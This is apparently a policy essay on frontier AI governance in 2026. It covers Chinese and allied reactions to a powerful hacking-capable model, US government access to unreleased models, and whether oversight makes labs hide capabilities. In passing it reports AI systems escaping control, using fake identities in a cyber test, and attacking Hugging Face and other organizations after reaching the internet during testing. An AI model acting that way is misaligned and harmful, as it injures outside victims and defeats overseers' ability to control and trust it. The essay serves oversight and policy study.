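Chinese labs also promised to catch up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that Dario Amodei put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos. Counted from April, that means China would catch up between October 2026 and April 2027, so Tang's forecast could come true without a change of pace and doesn't show that anybody had sped up.

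Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes joint tests of the model's hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Chinese labs were clearly advancing, but Moonshot had probably begun work on a model of this size before it heard of Mythos.

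### Signs of caution

In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said the country would strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on AI oversight. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning of risks. The commission went further on November 3, saying China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover models that a lab uses only internally, which a rule about releases would miss.

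Also in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

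The *Qiushi* essay suggests that the Chinese scepticism about superintelligence that Delaney described is weakening, at least among people who write for the Party. This may be good news if fear of losing control leads to restraint, but it could also make an attack on a rival's program more likely, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

China acted less cautiously than the speeches suggested. When Xi spoke, Moonshot was preparing to publish K3's weights, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them. The joint British and American test found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. One ChinaTalk writer saw no sign that officials had examined K3 closely before its release. Another suspected that Xi's speech was aimed mainly at foreigners, like his 2017 address to the World Economic Forum, which preceded a campaign of economic pressure on other countries.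 The planned law could be better evidence of caution, depending on what it requires and whether officials enforce it against a leading lab.

### Signs of both

Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that American officials were in early talks about how to keep China from accessing American models. A Chinese limit would keep a dangerous model away from foreign criminals but also let the Chinese state keep a useful weapon. Benincasa points out that Chinese law already requires researchers to report software flaws to security agencies, which can use them to break into foreign systems.

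Four ChinaTalk writers considered what Beijing would do when a Chinese lab built a model at the level of Mythos. It might allow an ordinary release, a staged one that began with ministries and trusted companies, or no release, with the real model kept inside labs and government. Two of the writers thought a staged release most likely, at 65 and 45 percent, and a third gave the staged and ordinary versions 45 percent each. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy most likely, partly because China has hidden strategic projects before and satellites can't show which chips a data center contains. By the first three writers' figures, there is a 55 to 80 percent chance that Chinese agencies would get such a model before the public did. If these informed guesses are right, China will soon have early visibility of its own, whether or not it copies the American scheme.

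At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* summarizes a *New York Times* report that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. China could have used the model to repair its own software or to attack other people's, and the Americans couldn't know which it intended.

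### Talks with Washington

Before 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wanted to discuss US restrictions on their industry. On April 24, 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the two sides planned recurring talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups. ChinaTalk reports that AI guardrails came up at the summit.

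Geopolitechs argues that Mythos was an important reason for the change, and part of its explanation involves early visibility. If American officials review models before release, American launches slow down and Chinese labs gain ground, so Washington has a reason to ask Beijing for similar reviews. Washington also gains little by restricting a hacking model if terrorists can get an equivalent one from China. A government that examines models early therefore has more to gain from talks than one that allows every release. This argument is about incentives and predates the summit, and Anthropic's public warnings might have led the same officials to hold talks even if no agency had examined Mythos.

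Some Chinese analysts are wary because they believe the United States proposes limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Some experts fear that testers would use joint tests to gather intelligence, since a thorough test might require access to a model's weights and training data. Others doubt that an American promise would survive the next change of government.

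By August the United States and China were preparing for another round of talks ahead of Xi's planned September 24 visit to the United States. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarizes a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials wanted a "win-win" tone. They were also drafting countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. On August 31 Bloomberg reported that China had rebuked Anthropic and set terms for the dialogue, in a story Deccan Chronicle ran as *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump was considering tighter controls on AI but worried that they might let China take the lead.

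### What China was reacting to

Chinese officials and companies were reacting to several things at once. Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do and had kept China from using it, American chip controls had been holding back Chinese labs for years, and the NSA was using the model. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* shows that the NSA's use was public knowledge by May. The table gives the most likely direct cause of each reaction, judging by its timing and what the people involved said.

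| Reaction | Sign of | Most likely direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| 360's tools for finding flaws | Racing | The announcement of Mythos and China's exclusion from it |
| Z.ai's promise to catch up | Racing | Commercial competition |
| Xi's speech, the *Qiushi* essay and the planned law | Caution | More capable models everywhere, and cases of models escaping control |
| Possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models | Both | The growing value and danger of Chinese models |
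| The request for Mythos | Both | Exclusion |
| Talks, with countermeasures in reserve | Both | Mythos, chip controls and the threat of US sanctions |

American security agencies may have contributed to several of these, but they are not the obvious cause of any. They probably contributed most to the fear, reported by Bloomberg in August, that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. The NSA is the agency most likely to do that, and the Cairo Review had already reported Chinese suspicion of the Anthropic engineers working at the NSA. But that fear is about the agency using the model, and government testing before release hardly figures in the reported complaints.

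To isolate the agencies' effect, researchers would need two models of similar ability, announced in similar terms and equally closed to China. The NSA would have seen one, and only a civilian office would have seen the other. If Chinese labs got more money or chips only after the first, the NSA's role would be the likely reason. No such pair exists, because the NSA has sought access to every frontier model.

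Timing could also help show what Beijing was reacting to. The labs' talks with the NSA about code-breaking began in the summer but stayed secret until December. A sudden increase in secret Chinese cryptography research in the autumn would suggest that Beijing had found out about the talks and was responding to them, though it might instead have been responding to the attacks Anthropic published in July. From December, the causes are harder to separate because the NSA's role and the discoveries were reported within days of each other.

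The best evidence would be Chinese records showing why officials approved a project. Historians of the Soviet bomb have had such documents, but the Chinese ones may stay closed for decades. Until then, Americans who meet Chinese experts in unofficial talks could ask whether Beijing would be less worried if a civilian body tested the models. The answers might be tactical, but they would be more useful than guesses based on speeches.

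### Britain loses its early look

American allies reacted to Mythos mainly by preparing their defenses. In June, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Singapore's cyber agency told critical infrastructure operators to reassess their security.

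Britain had more access to frontier models than other allies. Since 2023 its AI Security Institute had tested leading labs' models before release, under voluntary arrangements. In July it reported that Mythos 5 had used fake identities during a cyber test. In early September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. The company said the model was available only to some American organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On September 9, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor connected it with the July findings.

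On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed it the next day.

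A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. One was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, since a model that finds flaws in American software is dangerous until someone fixes them. But Britain already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with the United States, and a few testers at a government institute would add little to the risk of a leak. The other reason was that "they're American companies", and the official said Washington had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had typically tested models before release. Perhaps American agencies had always gone first and were now taking longer. If ownership was the real reason, Britain could not have satisfied Washington by improving its security.

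On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes this to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, interprets the change as a softer American line on international AI safety, though neither the administration nor the two companies had commented.

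Britain does not seem to have given up its own policy in return. Narayan planned to say in a speech the next day that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves, whereas Trump wanted them largely to do so. The British government was also preparing to make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to seek common international safety standards. Losing access did not push Britain into a race, and it may have strengthened the case there for international rules.

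### Visibility as a national privilege

The June export directive had already shown allies that they could lose the use of American models overnight. In September they learned that they could also lose access to unreleased models. Washington needed only a request to shut Britain out, and at least Anthropic seems to have complied. Britain had no treaty or law to rely on, so it had to ask for the access back. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing before the British episode, describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. The reversal shows that an ally can regain access by lobbying, at least if it is as close to Washington as Britain is and has a respected testing institute.

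An excluded ally could try to build its own frontier models, which would add another competitor to the race. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of states could do so. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows 2 to 3.5 times each year. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a backup.

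Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so American restrictions may push allies toward Chinese suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that erratic decisions about access were already making it harder for Washington to sell American AI abroad. If Beijing restricts its own best models, allies could lose that alternative too, though they would keep any models they had already downloaded.

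Exclusion also means fewer governments can check what a model does. The British institute is a civilian body that publishes many of its findings, so other countries can learn about a model's dangers without trusting the NSA. While the request was in force, those countries had to rely more on the labs' own accounts and on American agencies, including the NSA, whose tests are classified.

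## Whether the prospect of government involvement makes labs secretive

Under the voluntary American scheme, officials see only what a lab chooses to show them. A lab that expects a ban or an order in return may show them less, so a scheme meant to inform the government could leave it knowing less about the labs. Labs have many other reasons for secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from fear of government action.

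### Three kinds of secrecy

A lab can hide something from the state, for example by not telling the NSA that a new model has taken over most of its research. It can also be fully open with officials but keep the same fact from rivals and the public. The state can also impose secrecy by classifying what it learns, even if the lab is willing to publish it.

All three look like silence from outside, and the best way to tell them apart is to find out who did know. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help competing developers move faster. Since METR's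 staff saw the evidence and could publish their conclusions, this looks like secrecy toward rivals. But the redactions also keep the evidence from any official who has only the published version, and a company worried about officials could give the same explanation.

A lab that wants to hide a capability from its government has to hide it from nearly everyone, because officials read the news. If a lab boasts publicly about a capability, that is therefore good evidence that it isn't hiding that capability from the government.

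### When it pays to tell officials

Suppose a lab finds that a model can do something officials would worry about. If it tells them, it expects their intervention to cost it *D*, which covers delays, lost customers and limits on how it may use the model. If it says nothing, officials find out anyway with probability *p*. They then intervene as they would have done before, and add a penalty *L* for hiding. A lab that cares only about these costs will tell officials if

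*D* < *p*·(*D* + *L*)

The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | Cost of telling | Expected cost of hiding | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 10, *L* = 15, *p* = 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Tells |
| *D* rises to 20 | 20 | 17.5 | Hides |
| *D* = 20, but *p* rises to 0.6 | 20 | 21 | Tells |
| *D* = 20, but *L* rises to 25 | 20 | 22.5 | Tells |

Harsher intervention (a higher *D*) favors hiding because a lab that tells officials always faces it, while a lab that hides faces it only if officials find out. With *p* at 0.5, raising *D* by 10 adds 10 to the expected loss from telling but only 5 to the expected loss from hiding. The lab is indifferent between the two when *D* equals *p*·*L* / (1 − *p*), which is 15 with the table's original *L* and *p*.

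Penalties can't easily make up for poor detection. If *D* is 20 and officials have an even chance of finding out (*p* = 0.5), any penalty above 20 will lead the lab to disclose. If *p* is 0.1, the penalty must be above 180. For automated AI research, *p* could well be low, because a model with no customers leaves few traces outside the company.

In the summer of 2026 the White House gave labs reason to raise their estimates of both *D* and *L*. According to Leicht, it stopped Anthropic from expanding access through Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold off on GPT-5.6. He thinks the June ban on Fable 5 happened because the administration did not feel included, which would make the ban something like a penalty for going ahead alone. In his view, no sane developer will simply release a frontier model again. This gives labs a reason to talk to officials before a launch, but a much weaker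 reason to tell them about models they never plan to launch.

The June order may also discourage labs from asking whether a model they are still building is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks any model the NSA designates as covered is a strong candidate for export controls. The order doesn't define the advanced cyber capabilities that lead to a designation, sets no deadline for an answer and gives the developer little chance to challenge the result. Suppose a lab thinks the consequences are equally likely to cost it 5 or 35. Its expected cost is 20, so with the original *L* and *p* it keeps quiet, whereas it would have talked if a published rule had fixed the cost at 10.

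Wilson Sonsini also points out that the president can still demand such information from companies, as the Biden administration did. A lab that had to answer could hide something only by lying, which would raise both *p* and *L*.

### What the sum leaves out

Telling officials can benefit a lab. The government can help protect its model from foreign hackers, and an agency that likes the model may buy it. If something goes wrong later, the lab can say that officials knew about the danger and shared in the decision. Leicht thinks developers who believe they are close to superintelligence are frightened and will find it hard to resist giving up some of the responsibility. If these benefits were worth 5, the net cost of telling in the second row of the table would fall from 20 to 15, and the lab would tell officials.

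Secrecy also has benefits for a lab. A lab that kept an automated researcher to itself for six months would make faster progress during that time, and by then its products might be so valuable that officials would hesitate to interfere.

How much a lab loses from intervention also depends on whether its competitors face the same order. A lab that was stopped alone would lose customers to them, while stopping every lab might halve the loss to each. If that lowered *D* from 20 to 10, the lab in the table would disclose.

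The sum also assumes that a lab knows what its models can do. A lab that never runs a test has no result to hide, so a heavy penalty for concealment could encourage companies to test less. Test results can also be ambiguous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was not hiding the evidence, since it had given METR a private version of its report and much other unpublished data. But METR said much of the redacted evidence in its study of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. A lab that wanted to avoid officials could, without lying, choose the interpretation that left it with nothing to report.

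### Outsiders inside the labs

Since October 2026, two leading labs have let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

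On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz compares all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Terms |
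|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
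| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judge that the pilot falls well short of that. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

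Even so, a lab with something to hide would take a risk by letting these people in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see unfinished models are more likely to notice a capability the company has not reported, so they raise *p*.

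But these evaluators don't work for the government, and a company may prefer them for that reason. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and thinks the arrangement looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. Leicht likes outside evaluators partly because they could keep oversight away from the intelligence agencies. If evaluators are better at testing models than the NSA, the agency can't claim that only it can test them competently. If the labs reason the same way, the prospect of government involvement has made them more open, though only to people they chose.

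The labs had started giving evaluators access before government involvement became a serious prospect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16, months before the June order and the ban on Fable 5. METR reported that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By autumn, in a second study, Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence. This change can't simply be attributed to the government's actions in between, because the two studies had different subjects. The first was about models that act against their developers' wishes, and the second was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which competitors would find far more useful.

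### Companies that report their own accidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both incidents had victims who could have noticed and complained, so even a company that feared the state above all might have had reason to disclose them. If *p* was 0.95 and *L* was 15, a company would have disclosed the incident as long as *D* was below 285. These disclosures are therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do with a capability that had harmed nobody.

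The European Union's response could make labs more careful about what they say. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

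The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. A lab's lawyers might well conclude that its next incident report should be shorter. They could also conclude the opposite, since the office had complained that the companies disclosed too little, and the suspected offense is poor risk assessment, not publishing the incidents.

The EU may never impose a fine, because its AI Act exempts research and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, reporting an accident in internal research would carry little legal risk in Europe, but labs would have a reason to classify as much of their work as they can as research. The Commission's plans are too recent to have changed what either company discloses. A better test of their effect will be how much detail the labs give about their next serious accident, especially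 if nobody outside the lab has noticed it.

### Asking for restraint

Some people at the labs want more intervention. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September that AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to a race with OpenAI.

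OpenAI was also advertising the abilities that might worry officials most. It said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI presumably expected the benefits of publicity to outweigh any trouble with the government.

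Calls for restraint are easy to make, however. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have long taken one position in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can sincerely want limits that also bind its rivals and still fight a law that would expose its own records.

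The labs also had little reason to expect a general slowdown. Responding to the same debate, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. When the companies signed their accord with the White House at the end of September, Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The labs' openness with a government that promises to leave most decisions to them doesn't show how open they would be with one that planned to stop their research.

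### Secrecy that the state imposes

Government involvement has most clearly increased secrecy through the government's own rules. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and under the June order, officials will share results with developers only "as appropriate". A lab might learn that its model is covered without learning which ability put it over the threshold. It could then struggle to fix the problem or warn other labs.

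The White House has not published its testing framework, but the participating companies know what it contains. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the publication that the public can't judge whether the government's tests are relevant or any good.

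A lab in this scheme could be completely open with the NSA while the public learned very little. After the attack on Hugging Face, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had done it instead. The agency might have found the same faults, but it could have classified them, and other labs might have repeated them.

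A lab may also be less willing to talk if officials might classify its discovery, because it could then lose the right to publish the discovery, sell products based on it or let foreign employees work on it. These risks add to *D*. But a promise of confidentiality also protects trade secrets, so telling officials harms the lab less than telling the public. A lab that mainly fears its competitors may therefore prefer a secretive agency to an open regulator.

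### How a hidden capability would come to light

None of these cases shows a lab hiding a capability because it feared the state. In the best test so far, in the summer of 2026, labs told the NSA about their rapid progress toward breaking encryption, even though outsiders would have had trouble discovering it. With *p* that low, the sum favors hiding unless the lab expects telling to do it little harm or some good. The administration responded by asking the labs to stop the work. They now know that a report can lead to such a request, so if they take longer to report the next discovery of this kind, fear of intervention will be one plausible reason.

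This evidence can't rule out successful concealment, because it wouldn't include a capability that a lab had kept secret. The first sign of concealment might be a delay between the lab's staff measuring a capability and the company telling officials. Embedded evaluators could notice this delay in test records. Investigators could too, if the EU obtained internal documents or a court ordered a company to produce them. Bot Mutiny already lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among the consequences of OpenAI's incidents. An accident could also reveal a capability the company had never reported.

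Employees are probably the most likely source of disclosures. Coxon's public departure shows that some will speak out even when it hurts them. Leicht wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who see labs' joint work with the defense establishment. Classification makes whistleblowing riskier, because an employee who reveals a classified fact can go to prison even if the company was wrong to hide it.

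He also suggests an investigator modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and can demand evidence but has no direct power to regulate. Labs would be most likely to disclose what they know under an AI version of the board, because it would raise the chance of discovery without making the consequences of telling the truth much worse. The effect would be weaker if the investigator passed everything it learned to an agency that could ban the model.

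A delay between getting a result and disclosing it would not prove that the lab feared the government, because the lab might have been guarding against spies or competitors. Proof would require a witness or an internal message showing that someone proposed withholding the result because of what officials would do. Without such evidence, it would help to know who else had seen the result. If the lab had shown it to investors and business partners but not to the government, competition would be a poor explanation.

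## Whether the answer depends on which agency sees what

How much a lab tells officials depends partly on who will hear it and what they can do next, and the effect on a race may depend on the same things. Several critics of the current US scheme hold versions of this middle view. They want the government to know early, but with control over who learns what, so that officials are warned without gaining a new weapon or new power over the lab.

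### An intelligence agency or a civilian office

The simplest way to stop officials from turning a dangerous model into a weapon is to report it to an agency that has no use for such a weapon. A civilian office such as CAISI runs no hacking operations, so it would have no reason to pay for a better model. But CAISI can't tell whether Chinese hackers have already breached the lab, and it may lack the classified data needed to judge how much a model would help someone build a bomb.

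Leicht accepts a role for the intelligence agencies but doesn't want AI policy to become theirs alone. He thinks that as long as civilian agencies take part, some political oversight survives and Congress can still change course. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI and have the security agencies lend it staff and data. Khan (2026), in an Institute for Security and Technology markup of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the necessary clearances and channels between agencies don't yet exist in usable form. Setting them up might be harder than gathering the intelligence.

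A civilian office isn't always harmless, and whether an office is civilian matters less than whether the people who read the labs' reports also use or ban models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, suggests that either CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive sensitive reports from labs, but the bureau administers export controls. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for the country's nuclear warheads.

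The administration has given the job to people who do have other uses for AI. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build the system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and his job includes finding new technology for the military.

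### The model, or only a report about it

If labs sent officials warnings and test results but kept the model, even the NSA would have nothing new to use for breaking into foreign networks. CSET gives the example of an outside evaluator who finds that a model has become better at hacking. A coordinating office would pass the report to the Department of Homeland Security, which could prepare defenses. But CSET adds that the department might also use the new abilities for defense, and for that it would need the model.

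Officials who see only a report have to trust whoever wrote it. If the evidence is ambiguous, a lab could send them the mildest interpretation. A report that covered only the model's abilities could also make racing look more attractive, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A rule could require labs to include what they know about how well they can control the model, such as how often it has deceived its testers and how much of its work people check.

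Somebody must also decide what labs have to report. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A House bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* would have the Commerce Department set the thresholds after consulting developers. Automated research fits badly into any system built around accidents, because a lab whose models were doing most of its research, as it intended, would have no breach, hack or jailbreak to report.

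### Secret or published thresholds

Under the June order, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, since they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early, because the order contains none.

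Published criteria would make it harder for government control to grow by habit, because an official who has to apply a written rule can't so easily favor one customer or delay a launch by prolonging the tests. The criteria would also encourage labs to report by making the consequences easier to predict. The research centers would do less to limit government control. The Pentagon would choose them and already pays for much of their work, so they could correct the NSA's technical errors but would be badly placed to question what the military wanted a model for. Security agencies would also keep the final decision.

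If the U.S. government publishes its criteria, a lab could train a model to score just below a known threshold, and a foreign government could read the criteria as a list of what American models can nearly do. The U.S. government could avoid most of these problems by publishing the kind of ability it tests for and keeping the test questions secret.

CSET sees a case for keeping new capabilities ambiguous for a while so that officials have time to respond, but it warns that too much secrecy risks mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. Secrecy is also hard to end because, Leicht argues, classification strengthens the agencies' claim to stay in charge. If classification of a lab's report expired after, say, six months unless someone outside the agency renewed it, officials would have time to respond without gaining permanent control.

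### Knowing and stopping

OpenAI's blueprint separates knowledge from control more sharply than the other proposals. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a launch, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Large developers would also share measurements of how much AI was speeding up their own research, and certified private assessors would regularly check these figures and the labs' internal use of their models.

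A lab has less reason to hide things from an office that can't stop it, but such an office also can't hold every lab to the same limit, which is one of the main benefits supporters expect from early knowledge. Khan thinks "mandatory" comes close to meaning "advisory" here, since disclosure and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe. Because labs can launch once the deadline passes, the evaluation is weakest when the office is busiest. If CAISI could finish four evaluations a month and labs submitted six, about a third of the models would launch without one, and that share would rise as progress sped up. Khan suggests granting a limited extension when the office misses a deadline. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could probably do the assessments itself faster than it could build a private industry of assessors.

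Three stronger proposals are pending in Congress, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
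| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Any advanced model it had not approved for release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous releases, and research that advances too fast |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would put the administration's current practice into law. That would at least replace private requests with a procedure. The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

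A power like that could slow every American lab at once, but it would also give the state much of the control that opponents of early visibility fear. A president who wanted to win a race could direct the same office to set generous limits. The power might also come too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

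Anthropic's position on the government's power to stop deployments is unclear. Khan recounts that in June 2026 it proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder than before to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

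### Keeping the knowledge at home or sharing it

OpenAI argues that developers will feel more pressure to compete if nobody shares measurements of how far AI is improving itself. It wants democratic countries to use the existing network of national AI safety institutes to agree on how to measure and communicate this progress. Shared figures could keep a government from racing against an imaginary breakthrough, as the United States did during the missile gap. They could also ease foreign suspicion that every official's visit to a lab is part of a military program.

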